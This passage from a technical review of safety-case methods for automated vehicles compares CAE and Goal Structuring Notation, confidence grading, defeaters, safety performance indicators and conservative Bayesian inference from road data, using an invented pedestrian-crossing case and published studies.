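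The framework instead divides the work of development. The top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, is reduced to the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim is that those requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits into three phases, each with stages taken from international standards.

| Phase | Stages |
|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | Elicitation, analysis, specification, checking, management |
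| Verification and validation | Analysis of test requirements, planning, test design, test environment, execution, closure |
| Post-deployment | Monitoring, incident handling, change management, updates and maintenance |

Each stage splits again according to 5M1E, a checklist from factory quality control that stands for man, machine, material, method, measurement and environment. Chen and colleagues redefine the six factors for safety cases:

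- material is what people produce or use, such as datasets, requirements and test results;
- method is the process for producing it;
- machine is the tools they use;
- man is the staff responsible;
- environment is the organisation, its policies and its working conditions, and not the road;
- measurement is the evaluation of the other five.

Fifteen stages with five factors each, plus a measurement of every factor, make 150 subcases before any doubts are added. Because a diagram of that size would be hard to draw and maintain, the case uses fifteen Excel worksheets, one for each combination of a phase and a factor other than measurement. Software to turn the worksheets into diagrams is future work.

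The published case study fills in three worksheets. They cover the material for requirements engineering, the staff for verification and validation, and the methods for post-deployment. Measurement appears as a side claim attached to each piece of evidence:

| Evidence | Measurement claim | Measurement evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test manager's CV | The manager is suitably qualified and experienced. | A report based on interviews or workshops |
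| The prioritised requirements | They meet quality criteria from several standards. | A validation report and a score for the datasets |
| The documented method for monitoring vehicles | The method has passed an audit. | An audit report based on two vehicle standards |

Bloomfield and Rushby use side claims to explain why a step from one claim to another works, whereas Chen and colleagues use them mainly to vouch for the quality of a document or a person. These quality checks are useful, but they resemble Waymo's scores for procedures more than a judgement about the vehicle.

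The published worksheets do not include the verification and validation material, where results from driving tests would belong. The case study therefore shows how to organise a case for an end-to-end system, but not how to argue that the network drives safely. The hardest question is whether the requirements are complete and correct, which is a side claim near the top of the case. Chen and colleagues say that the operational domain is too large to cover exhaustively. Splitting the work into 150 subcases makes a team less likely to forget to check its tools or staff, but does much less to reveal a situation on the road that nobody has thought of.

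Long templates also encourage mechanical answers. In the worksheet about staff, the claim for the test execution stage is about the people who set up the test environment, apparently copied from the row above. This error is harmless in a published example, but in a real case it would leave one claim without support while the table looked complete. The sample worksheets have no column for defeaters, so a team could fill in every cell without recording an objection, although recording objections is central to Assurance 2.0.

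Chen and colleagues list confidence measurement, the management of residual doubts and the practical handling of defeaters among the remaining weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. They acknowledge that their own measurements rely on qualitative criteria, which are not enough to support arguments from complex evidence. The exception is OASISS, a method for scoring the datasets that developers use to train and test end-to-end systems. For other kinds of evidence, they say researchers still need to find or develop ways to quantify confidence. In the published worksheets, most measurement claims state only that an item has met its criteria or passed an audit, so a narrow pass looks the same as an excellent result.

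## How does graded CAE compare with Goal Structuring Notation?

Chen and colleagues wrote their case in worksheets, but many developers draw theirs, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is one of the most common ways to do it. Most of the grading schemes described so far started from CAE or from no particular notation. To check whether GSN lacks grading, we need to separate the notation from the method an assessor uses with it.

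### Origin and elements

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s in the ASAM-II project, whose partners included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, the team first tried to apply Toulmin's model directly. The model suits a single step, such as inferring Harry's nationality from his birthplace. But industrial users needed to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, because the data for one step of a safety case are often the conclusion of another. The team therefore combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering technique for breaking a system's goals into smaller ones.

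The notation has had a written standard since 2011. Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, now maintain it. Adelard, the consultancy that set out CAE, is one of the contributors named in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), so the two formats do not belong to rival camps. The standard defines six main elements:

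| GSN element | Shape | Content | Nearest part of CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence | Claim or sub-claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A brief description of how the sub-goals support the goal | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, document or limit on the scope of a claim | No separate part; usually in the wording of the claim |
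| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement deliberately left without support | Assumption |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The reason for a goal's wording or for the choice of strategy | Argument |

Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that nobody has developed yet.

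The table is one reasonable mapping, and others exist. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, matches CAE's argument to GSN's justification in slides from 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, close relatives of CAE, as a simplified form of GSN. Software can also convert a case between formats. OMG, a standards body for software modelling, publishes a common data model for assurance cases and describes GSN and CAE as layers on top of it. SCSC has defined how to translate GSN to and from that model.

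### The crossing case in both formats

In CAE, the invented crossing case looks like this:

```
CLAIM     The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings well
          enough for driverless service in the district.
ARGUMENT  The vehicle is always either working as designed or
          faulty. If it passes scenarios that represent the
          district, it yields when working as designed. If faults
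          lead to a safe stop, it hits nobody when faulty.
  CLAIM C1  The vehicle passes the crossing scenarios.
    EVIDENCE  Simulation and closed-course tests
  CLAIM C2  The scenarios represent the district's crossings.
    EVIDENCE  Recorded road data
  CLAIM C3  Sensor and brake faults lead to a safe stop.
    EVIDENCE  Fault injection
```

The same case in GSN might look like this:

```
GOAL G1   The vehicle yields to pedestrians at crossings well
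          enough for driverless service in the district.
  CONTEXT     Map of the district; definition of "well enough"
  ASSUMPTION  The speed limit stays at 30 km/h.
  STRATEGY    Argument over normal operation and faults
    JUSTIFICATION  The vehicle is always either working as
                   designed or faulty.
    GOAL C1   The vehicle passes the crossing scenarios.
      ASSUMPTION  The simulator reproduces the sensors and
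                  brakes faithfully.
      SOLUTION    Simulation and closed-course tests
    GOAL C2   The scenarios represent the district's crossings.
      SOLUTION    Recorded road data
    GOAL C3   Sensor and brake faults lead to a safe stop.
      SOLUTION    Fault injection
```

The claims and the evidence are identical. What has changed is where the writer puts everything else.

### Where the formats differ

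In CAE, the author explains in the argument why the sub-claims are enough. In GSN, that explanation may be in the strategy, in the justification, or nowhere. A strategy is optional, and SCSC notes that the claims and the connections between them stay the same with or without it. One of the standard's examples, "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards", explains how the author divided the goal but not why the division is complete. In that example, completeness depends on an attached assumption that all credible hazards have been identified.

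A GSN diagram can therefore follow every rule of the notation while leaving out the step that an assessor most needs to judge. In the crossing case, GSN has no required place for the two "if" sentences of the CAE argument. CAE offers only modest protection against this omission, because a writer can still give a thin argument or, in a table like Waymo's, leave it out. The side claims in Assurance 2.0 offer more protection, but Assurance 2.0 is a stricter method, and a GSN user could write the same condition as an extra goal.

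The second real difference is how the two notations handle context. In GSN, a context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so the author does not need to repeat it. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to. CAE, as Bishop and colleagues describe it, has assumptions but no comparable rule for which parts of the argument they apply to.

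This affects grading, because an assessor who finds the same assumption under two CAE claims, such as the speed limit under C1 and C3, may count the doubt about it twice. In the GSN version, the assumption appears once, at the top, so it is natural to reduce confidence for it only once. GSN doesn't calculate the reduction, and an author can still attach the assumption in the wrong place, but the diagram shows how much of the argument depends on it.

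Both formats are also weak at showing whether a parent needs all its sub-claims or only some of them, which matters for grades. Under SCSC's rules, two strategies under one goal are both required, but the standard's guidance also has an example in which one of three supporting goals fails and the parent remains valid with weaker support. A diagram of the crossing case would look the same as that example, with three goals under one parent, although losing C2 makes the results behind C1 almost useless. An assessor who wants to calculate a grade has to add how the sub-claims combine, as Hobbs and Lloyd do by choosing between noisy-AND and noisy-OR.

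### Confidence arguments at assurance claim points

GSN users deal with doubt about a step by dividing the case into a risk argument, which covers how the developer has controlled the hazards, and confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk argument. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, marks each place in the risk argument that a confidence argument supports. Version 3 of the GSN standard made this symbol official.

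If the square is on a solution or a context, the confidence argument is about whether the document itself is trustworthy. If the square is on an arrow, the argument is about whether the document is appropriate for the claim, or whether the sub-goals are enough to support their parent. Nair and colleagues also divided confidence in evidence into trustworthiness and appropriateness, but gave each a score.

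SCSC illustrates the method with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument refers to the pump's design documentation, and two squares mark separate doubts about it. Each confidence argument lists the "assurance deficits" (the remaining reasons for doubt) and covers whether there is any counter-evidence and how much the safety argument would be affected if the doubt were justified.

| | Trustworthiness | Appropriateness |
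|---|---|---|
| Deficit | The word processor may have corrupted the document. | The patient may have altered the pump, so the document no longer describes it. |
| Counter-evidence | Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor. | Nobody has reported tampering by patients. |
| Sensitivity | Tests of the finished pump should reveal a defect in the document. | The pump's own checks would probably detect tampering and raise an alarm. |

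The sensitivity line is the more useful of the two. An absence of reports is strong evidence only if somebody would have noticed and reported the problem. Suppose the developer of the crossing case attached a square to the arrow between C2 and the road recordings, and named the lack of Saturday-night recordings as a deficit. The developer could truthfully write that nobody has reported unusual behaviour on Saturday nights, even though nobody has looked. The sensitivity line would expose this gap, because no other part of the argument would reveal a situation missing from the scenarios.

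### Challenges in version 3

The 2021 standard also lets reviewers draw objections into the diagram. A dashed arrow runs from a challenge to the part it challenges, and a cross marks any part the challenge has defeated. A challenge can be a solution, which refers to counter-evidence, or a goal with its own argument. Reviewers can challenge a challenge too. If the developer answers the objection about Saturday nights with new recordings, the cross moves from C2 to the objection.

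These challenges serve the same purpose as the defeaters in Assurance 2.0, but the two approaches use "rebut" and "undercut" differently, which could confuse a reader of both. For Bloomfield and Rushby, a video of the vehicle driving through an occupied crossing is a rebutting defeater. The GSN guidance uses "rebut" for a challenge from a goal and "undercut" for a challenge from a solution, so the same video, as a solution, would undercut the claim. SCSC acknowledges that its standard uses the two words inconsistently and plans to correct this.

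In GSN, a reviewer cannot attach an objection to just one of the arrows from several sub-goals to their parent, because GSN treats those arrows as one indivisible inference. If the diagram has no strategy, the reviewer has to add one before challenging it. This extra step is helpful in the case of the police officer who waves people across, because someone has to write down the reasoning that the officer undermines.

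Experts judge how a defeated goal affects the goals above it. In SCSC's example with three supporting goals, they decide that the parent survives the loss of one, but that support for it, and for everything that relies on it, is weaker. The notation has a symbol for a defeated goal but no way to mark weaker support. The guidance suggests that authors record their reasons in the accompanying text. A confidence grade would add a word or number for the strength of support.

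### A grade compared with a confidence argument

Suppose one assessor gives C2 a grade of 0.90 and another writes a confidence argument for it.

| | Grade of 0.90 | Confidence argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals | How strong the assessor considers the support, and how it compares with the support for C1 and C3 | Which doubts somebody considered and why each is tolerable |
| Hides | The reasons, unless the assessor records them separately | How close the decision was, and what many tolerable doubts amount to together |
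| Costs | A judgement for each claim and each inference, and a method for combining them | A further argument, with its own evidence, at each marked point |

Confidence arguments quickly add work. The top of the insulin pump's safety argument has only six elements (a goal, a strategy and four items of context), but SCSC's diagram marks nine assurance claim points on it. Each point should have its own confidence argument, and this part of the safety argument does not yet address any hazards. A sceptical reader can also doubt the claims and evidence in a confidence argument, so the people writing the safety case have to decide when to stop adding arguments.

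Nine doubts can also each be judged "acceptable" when their total is not. If each of the nine points left a doubt of 2 per cent and all nine had to hold, confidence could be as low as 0.82, which is 1 minus the sum of the doubts. It would be about 0.83 if the doubts were independent. A reader of nine confidence arguments would not see this total.

But a reader who sees only 0.90 beside C2 can't tell that recordings from Saturday nights are missing. An honest confidence argument lists the missing recordings, so the developer knows what to do next. While the developer is still improving the case, that is usually more useful than the number. The two also work well together, because a confidence argument can serve as the written reason for a grade.

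### GSN in automated driving

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, propose a general GSN structure for automated vehicles. The team came from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and TÜV SÜD. They found plenty of advice on safety arguments but no explicit list of what the structure of one for an automated vehicle must contain, so they drew up ten requirements, eight from the literature and two from their own experience with people who have to read such arguments. The result has six parts:

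- a product argument, that the vehicle meets its risk criteria in its operational design domain;
- a process argument, that the organisation is capable of developing such a vehicle;
- a conformance argument, about voluntary standards;
- a compliance argument, about the law;
- a contextualisation argument, which explains the system and the terms to outsiders;
- a soundness argument, about how the authors dealt with uncertainty in the argument itself.

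The crossing case would belong almost entirely to the product argument. Loba and colleagues divide that argument into global criteria, which engineers check with driving statistics, and criteria for particular scenarios, both known and unknown. C1 concerns the known scenarios. People stepping out between parked vans on a Saturday night are an unknown scenario until somebody records it.

Loba and colleagues place confidence in the soundness argument. They want it to explain why the case uses particular assurance claim points and how these together give enough confidence, which would address the problem of the nine separate verdicts. They mention independent reviews, defeaters and Subjective Logic as possible methods, but don't discuss the argument's contents in depth because they say its methods are the same for any technology. The structure therefore has a place for grades, but they give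 no worked examples. They also call an argument sound when domain experts judge that its remaining uncertainty is low enough. Bloomfield and Rushby reserve the word for a valid argument with true premises, so "sound" may be a weaker claim in a GSN case than in Assurance 2.0.

A case can contain many probabilities without grading confidence at all. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, use GSN to argue that a vehicle is safe for pedestrians. They start from a limit on how often collisions may happen. Impacts below 10 km/h may occur at most once in 100,000 hours of driving. On city roads with a speed of 50 km/h, they assume that a pedestrian appears in the vehicle's path once in 1,000 hours. The vehicle may therefore hit the pedestrian in at most one such encounter in a hundred:

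1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01

For impacts above 40 km/h, the limit is one in a billion hours, and the same calculation gives one in a million encounters.

The next step is a computer-checked mathematical proof that the vehicle never hits a pedestrian if four conditions hold: the sensors locate the pedestrian to within a stated error, the planning software brakes as hard as it can once the situation is no longer safe, the brakes deliver what the software requests to within a stated error, and pedestrians move no faster than a stated speed. Real components sometimes violate their conditions, so the developer divides the 0.01 limit among sensing, planning and braking. The three probabilities of violation must add up to no more than that limit.

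The figures in the GSN diagram are budgets for failures, although the arithmetic resembles the sum of doubts. A hypothetical share of 0.005 for the sensors would allow them to violate their condition in one encounter in 200, but it would not imply 99.5 per cent confidence in any claim. If engineers tested the sensors in 600 independent encounters without a violation, they would have about 95 per cent statistical confidence that the sensors keep to that budget. The diagram does not include confidence figures of this kind.

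The notation makes one weakness in this case easy to find, because it shows the limit on pedestrians' speed as an assumption, with no evidence behind it. Krook and colleagues say that developers must validate the limit for the roads in question. The assumption also has no share of the 0.01 budget, so if the three components use all of it, even a small chance that somebody crosses faster than the limit puts the total over budget.

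Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published a safety case framework in 2023. Loba and colleagues describe its format as "oriented toward GSN". The published framework shows the upper levels of the argument without the evidence for the claims, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Aurora grades those claims internally.

### Graded GSN and ungraded CAE

All four combinations of format and grading exist:

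| | With confidence grades | Without confidence grades |
|---|---|---|
| CAE | The probabilities of Bloomfield and Rushby; Waymo's scores | Most of the worksheets of Chen and colleagues |
| GSN | Subjective opinions in the cone-detection argument of Herd and Heinemann | The pedestrian case of Krook and colleagues |

Most of the propagation methods need only a set of claims, the links between them and a rule for each link. Both formats supply the claims and links, so the product rule gives the crossing case the same 0.69 in either. A CAE user would write the grade for the inference beside the argument. A GSN user could write it at an assurance claim point, drawn as a square, on the arrow between the top goal and the strategy. They would avoid the arrows below the strategy because SCSC considers a square there ambiguous.

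A comparison between graded CAE and ungraded GSN mixes two choices, which notation to use and whether to grade confidence. If a company moved from ungraded GSN to graded CAE and its reviewers began to find more weak claims, the improvement might come from the grading, from the explicit argument boxes, or from going through the whole case again. To find out, the company would have to grade some of its GSN cases and leave some of its CAE cases ungraded.

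The choice of format still somewhat affects how well the grading goes. CAE makes it easier to remember that the inference needs a grade, and GSN's rule about context helps assessors avoid counting a shared assumption twice. Neither advantage justifies rewriting an existing case in the other format, since a GSN author can make strategies compulsory and a CAE author can state the scope of each assumption.

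### Leveson's objection

The best-known criticism of these structures is that they encourage confirmation bias. Leveson criticised the whole safety case approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and in other papers. One of the problems Leveson identifies, according to Hawkins in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is that authors look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already chosen. According to Andrew Rae's summary in a mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Leveson also argues that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts the mindset of its authors instead of acting as their adversary.

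Charles Haddon-Cave raised this concern in Britain when he led the official review into a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. He found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was essentially a "paperwork" exercise. He warned that a top goal such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and criticised consultants for producing GSN charts several yards long.

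The complaint about the charts is specific to GSN, but the rest applies equally to CAE, because the top claim of a CAE case is just as positive as a top goal and its authors have the same reasons to want it to be true. Waymo's team accepted that even its tables might encourage the bias. Grades don't remove the problem either, because an author who hopes the vehicle is safe can grade the evidence generously. A confirmation measure such as Good's makes that harder.

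Several engineers have replied that the bias, if it exists, isn't peculiar to safety cases. In the exchange with Rae, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why engineers who check civil aircraft designs, and who work largely with prescribed requirements, don't suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to another thread on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case and prescriptive regimes, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors approached it. One participant there conceded that safety cases might more often lead people to judge wrongly that a system is "acceptably safe", but objected to "confirmation bias" as the explanation.

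A rail engineer in that thread offered a counterexample. An official inquiry into an accident at Waterfall, Australia, had recommended emergency door releases for passenger trains, and the engineer set out to show in a safety case that they made a train safer. Instead, the evidence showed that removing or disabling them would reduce risk. The engineer added that a dishonest author can ignore bad test results under prescriptive rules too.

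The door release example shows that a safety case can overturn its author's expectation, but not how often this happens, because an engineer remembers the claim that collapsed and may never learn of a false one that survived. The replies about aircraft are also limited, because an assessor's impression that colleagues are unbiased is weak evidence about a bias that people don't notice in themselves. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, took the problem more seriously and reported that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

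Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a bold statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Comparing industries cannot settle whether safety cases affect accident rates, because offshore drilling is more dangerous than many other kinds of work, whatever documents the regulator requires. The comparison also doesn't show whether GSN is worse than CAE.

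The challenge notation in version 3 is partly a response to this criticism. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links it directly to Haddon-Cave's remarks about bias. The notation shows objections in the diagram, as defeaters do in Assurance 2.0, but somebody still has to think of them. Whoever wrote the crossing case is poorly placed to do so, having already decided that weekday mornings were enough. An outside reviewer with time to visit the district on a Saturday night and permission to cross out C2 would do more to reduce the bias than a change of format.

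## How do grades change once the vehicles are on the road?

Before release, an assessor grades a safety case, whether written in CAE or GSN, for one version of the software on one set of roads. After release, developers update the software, the roads change, and the fleet produces new data. The developer then has to decide which grades still hold and how much the new data should change them.

### Why a grade goes stale

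In the invented crossing case, the vehicle stays within its limit of one failure per million encounters because 80 per cent of encounters happen by day, when it fails 0.5 times per million, and only 20 per cent at night, when it fails twice per million. In December, half of the encounters may happen after dark. The overall rate would then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.25 per million, and the claim would be false even though the vehicle had not changed.

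*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a vehicle's surroundings by which scenarios are possible and how often each occurs. A change of season alters only the frequencies, while a move to a new district alters them more abruptly and may add new scenarios. Sensor data can also drift slowly, as lenses get scratched or a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular.

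After a software update, the old test results and mileage come from a program that no longer drives the car. If failures have become rarer with each release, a developer could extend that trend to the next one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, which included 528 disengagements, occasions when control passed to a human driver. After they corrected the models for past bias, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests but not for safety decisions. The latest update may have made the vehicle much worse, and a forecast based on earlier releases can't reflect that until the next failure.

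### Safety performance indicators

Developers watch for changes in confidence grades with safety performance indicators (SPIs), the measurements with thresholds that UL 4600 requires. Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that developers mostly collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, and use SPIs to detect signs that a claim might be false.

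A lagging SPI counts harm or near-harm that has already happened, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations, and usually belongs to a claim near the top of the case. A leading SPI measures something that tends to go wrong before anyone gets hurt, such as the rate at which sensors malfunction or the perception software misses objects, and belongs to a claim lower down. In the crossing case, near misses per million encounters would be a lagging SPI for the top claim, while the share of pedestrians whom the LIDAR detects but the camera misses would be a leading one. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging SPIs alone, because they would reveal a problem only after it had caused harm or near-harm.

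According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), a claim is false if its safety performance indicator (SPI) is violated, but it can also be false while the SPI stays within the threshold. For instance, the camera and the LIDAR might both miss the same pedestrian, and the leading SPI would not register the miss.

Whether a violation refutes the claim depends on the threshold. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle fails to yield in fewer than one in a million encounters, and the SPI allows no failures in any block of 100,000 encounters. A vehicle exactly at the claimed limit would still violate the SPI in about 10 per cent of blocks, and a vehicle ten times worse would violate it in about 63 per cent. A violation is more than six times as likely with the worse vehicle, which makes it good evidence against the claim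 but not a refutation. A graded case can reflect this with a lower grade, whereas without grades the claim can only be kept or rejected.

The developer also has to respond in time. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds and shrinking the service area to grounding the whole fleet, followed by changes to the software, the safety case or the SPIs themselves. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* takes the strict view that a safety argument should never be invalid after deployment, so violations have to prompt a revision before the risk becomes unreasonable. Developers can do this only if they set the thresholds for leading SPIs with some margin.

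Nobody can be sure in advance that the chosen SPIs give enough warning. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the SPIs. One meta-SPI raises an alarm when a loss occurs even though no SPI lower in the case was violated. If a car hit someone on a crossing while every perception measurement looked normal, the developer would know that the measurements had missed something. The developer could then improve the set of SPIs, but only after someone had been hit.

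At release, every SPI should be within its threshold, but as Wagner and Carlan acknowledge, little data supports that result. By the formula for failure-free tests, 50,000 encounters without a failure give only 5 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one per million encounters. The grade at this stage therefore has to rest almost entirely on the work done before release.

### The cone detector

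Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use SPI measurements to update grades automatically. Their example is a function that recognises motorway construction sites, and the claim concerns YOLOv8, a neural network that finds the traffic cones. In tests before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the claim a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

That uncertainty accounts only for the limited number of cones, so it would be just as small if all 2,440 had stood upright in sunshine. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add uncertainty for what they don't know about the dataset's quality.

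The choice of how much uncertainty to add also determines how much road data can change the grade and how soon that data will outweigh the tests. Raising the uncertainty to 0.10, and reducing belief and disbelief proportionally, to 0.861 and 0.039, would give the opinion the weight of only 18 observations instead of 2,440. Ten good observations would then raise belief from 0.861 to 0.907, but would have raised the original 0.956 by less than 0.001.

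The SPI monitor works on windows of ten camera frames. It counts a violation for each frame in which the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. The numbers of good and bad frames are then converted into an opinion in the same way as the test results. A window without violations has a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. A window with three violations has a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and the same uncertainty.

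The rule then updates the claim in two steps. First, it combines the window with the current opinion using cumulative fusion, which adds the counts. Then it applies the refuting challenger, an operator from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations. The operator leaves uncertainty unchanged because a violation is evidence against the claim, not a gap in knowledge.

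For illustration, assume that the share of belief it moves equals the window's disbelief:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.861 | 0.039 | 0.100 |
| After a window without violations | 0.907 | 0.026 | 0.067 |
| After three violations, fusion only | 0.807 | 0.126 | 0.067 |
| After three violations, fusion and refutation | 0.605 | 0.328 | 0.067 |

With fusion alone, belief would be back above its starting value after two clean windows. With the refutation, it takes six.

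Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the rule in the driving simulator CARLA. In one drive, the network missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Belief in the claim dropped together with belief in the SPI and then recovered slowly. By the end of the drive, the opinion was more certain than at the start but had a lower belief. They also compared three other stretches of driving:

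- with repeated violations, uncertainty turned mainly into disbelief;
- without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell;
- in a short stretch at night, some uncertainty remained because there was too little data.

The rule therefore behaved as its designers intended. The simulations didn't test whether the grades were right, for example whether a claim with a belief of 0.9 held more often than one with 0.6. They also depended on the simulator to supply the true position of every cone. On a real road, the developer would need people, another sensor or a slower but more accurate network to find the cones the first network missed.

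The monitor can overstate the network's performance in two ways. It counts a frame with no cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty motorway would raise belief in the network's ability to detect cones. It also counts a frame as a violation only if the network misses at least half of the cones, so a network that missed 40 per cent in every frame would get a perfect record, even though the tests had shown a miss rate of about 4 per cent. A developer could fix the first problem by ignoring frames without cones, and the second by counting cones instead of frames.

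### The price of an immediate penalty

Under Bayes' rule, a few violations after a long good record barely change the estimate. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from Bayesian updating because they want a violation to have a prompt and visible effect. This is reasonable for an alarm. If a camera bracket has just worked loose, last month's clean record is little help in predicting the next minute, and a grade that barely moves would give the operator no reason to act.

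The drawback is that the result no longer measures the probability of the claim and now depends heavily on the order of events. Suppose a network starts with no record and completes 10,000 frames without a violation, then has three violations in the next window. Adding the counts would leave belief at 0.9995, but under the illustrative version of the rule it falls to about 0.75. Because uncertainty stays very low, the opinion now looks like one based on 10,000 observations of which a quarter were bad, and the network needs about 40,000 clean frames to return to 0.95. If the same three violations had come in the first window, the later 10,000 clean frames would have brought belief above 0.999.

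To soften the reaction to a drop, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when it lasts for a set time or number of observations. They also suggest separate sub-claims for leading and lagging SPIs, with immediate penalties for the leading ones and ordinary fusion for the lagging ones. Operators could also keep two figures: an alarm level that reacts at once and a probability updated by Bayes' rule. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) take a Bayesian approach. They link measurements to parts of a safety case and use counts from operation to revise the probabilities of events such as an aircraft leaving the side of a runway while taxiing.

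Both steps of the cone rule also assume that the windows are independent. At 30 frames a second, a window lasts a third of a second, and a cone hidden in one window is usually still hidden in the next. An hour of driving produces 10,800 windows and an uncertainty of about 0.00002, even if the car passed only three construction sites. For overlapping evidence, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, under which a second identical window leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The correct uncertainty for successive windows lies between the results of these two methods. A simple improvement would be to count each construction site once, which would give three observations for that hour. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to model the correlation between windows in later work.

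### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian updating of a failure rate requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible rate before the assessor sees the road data. Few assessors could justify such a detailed belief, yet the result depends heavily on it if the vehicle has had no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is at most one in ten million". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the road data.

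For driving without failures, Zhao and colleagues' theorem reduces to a short formula. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, p the less demanding rate in the claim, and n the number of failure-free encounters. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula comes from the most conservative prior that fits the assessor's statement. That prior puts all the doubt on vehicles just worse than p, because they are the bad vehicles most likely to pass the test by luck, and all the belief on vehicles exactly at ε, because they are the good vehicles least likely to pass it.

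In the crossing case, let the claim be one failure in a million encounters and the goal one in ten million. An assessor with a prior confidence of 0.8 has a guaranteed confidence of 0.84 after 300,000 failure-free encounters and 0.91 after a million. The amount needed for 95 per cent depends strongly on the prior:

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed for 95 per cent confidence |
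|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 million |
| 0.8 | 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million |
| 0.1 | 5.7 million |

The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires about three million. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths. The classical method, used in a RAND Corporation study, requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle is as safe as human drivers in the United States. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

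The method makes conservative assumptions about everything except the assessor's stated confidence. An assessor who states 0.9 when the evidence justifies 0.5 cuts the required driving in the crossing case by three-quarters. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the verification of simple safety monitors, which can stop the car without relying on machine learning, but they consider how to justify very strong priors an unsolved problem. The prior also limits what the assessor can claim. If it doesn't specify any confidence in rates below one in ten million, no amount of good driving will support a claim below that rate.

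A single failure greatly increases the driving needed to reach a given level of confidence. Suppose the assessor also believes that no vehicle can do better than one failure in a billion encounters, because brakes and tyres sometimes fail. With a prior confidence of 0.8, one failure raises the driving needed for 95 per cent confidence from 1.7 million encounters to about 8.5 million. The increase is this large because the assessor never said how good a good vehicle would be. It might be nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect vehicle would almost never have failed, so the failure counts heavily against this vehicle being a good one. In Zhao and colleagues' example with one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

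### Carrying evidence across a change

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. After a change to the vehicle, a developer could discard the earlier evidence, which wastes whatever is still relevant, or keep counting it in full, which may be reckless. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended conservative inference to cover the failure rates before and after the change. The assessor states how confident they are that the vehicle is no worse after the change, and the old evidence then counts in part.

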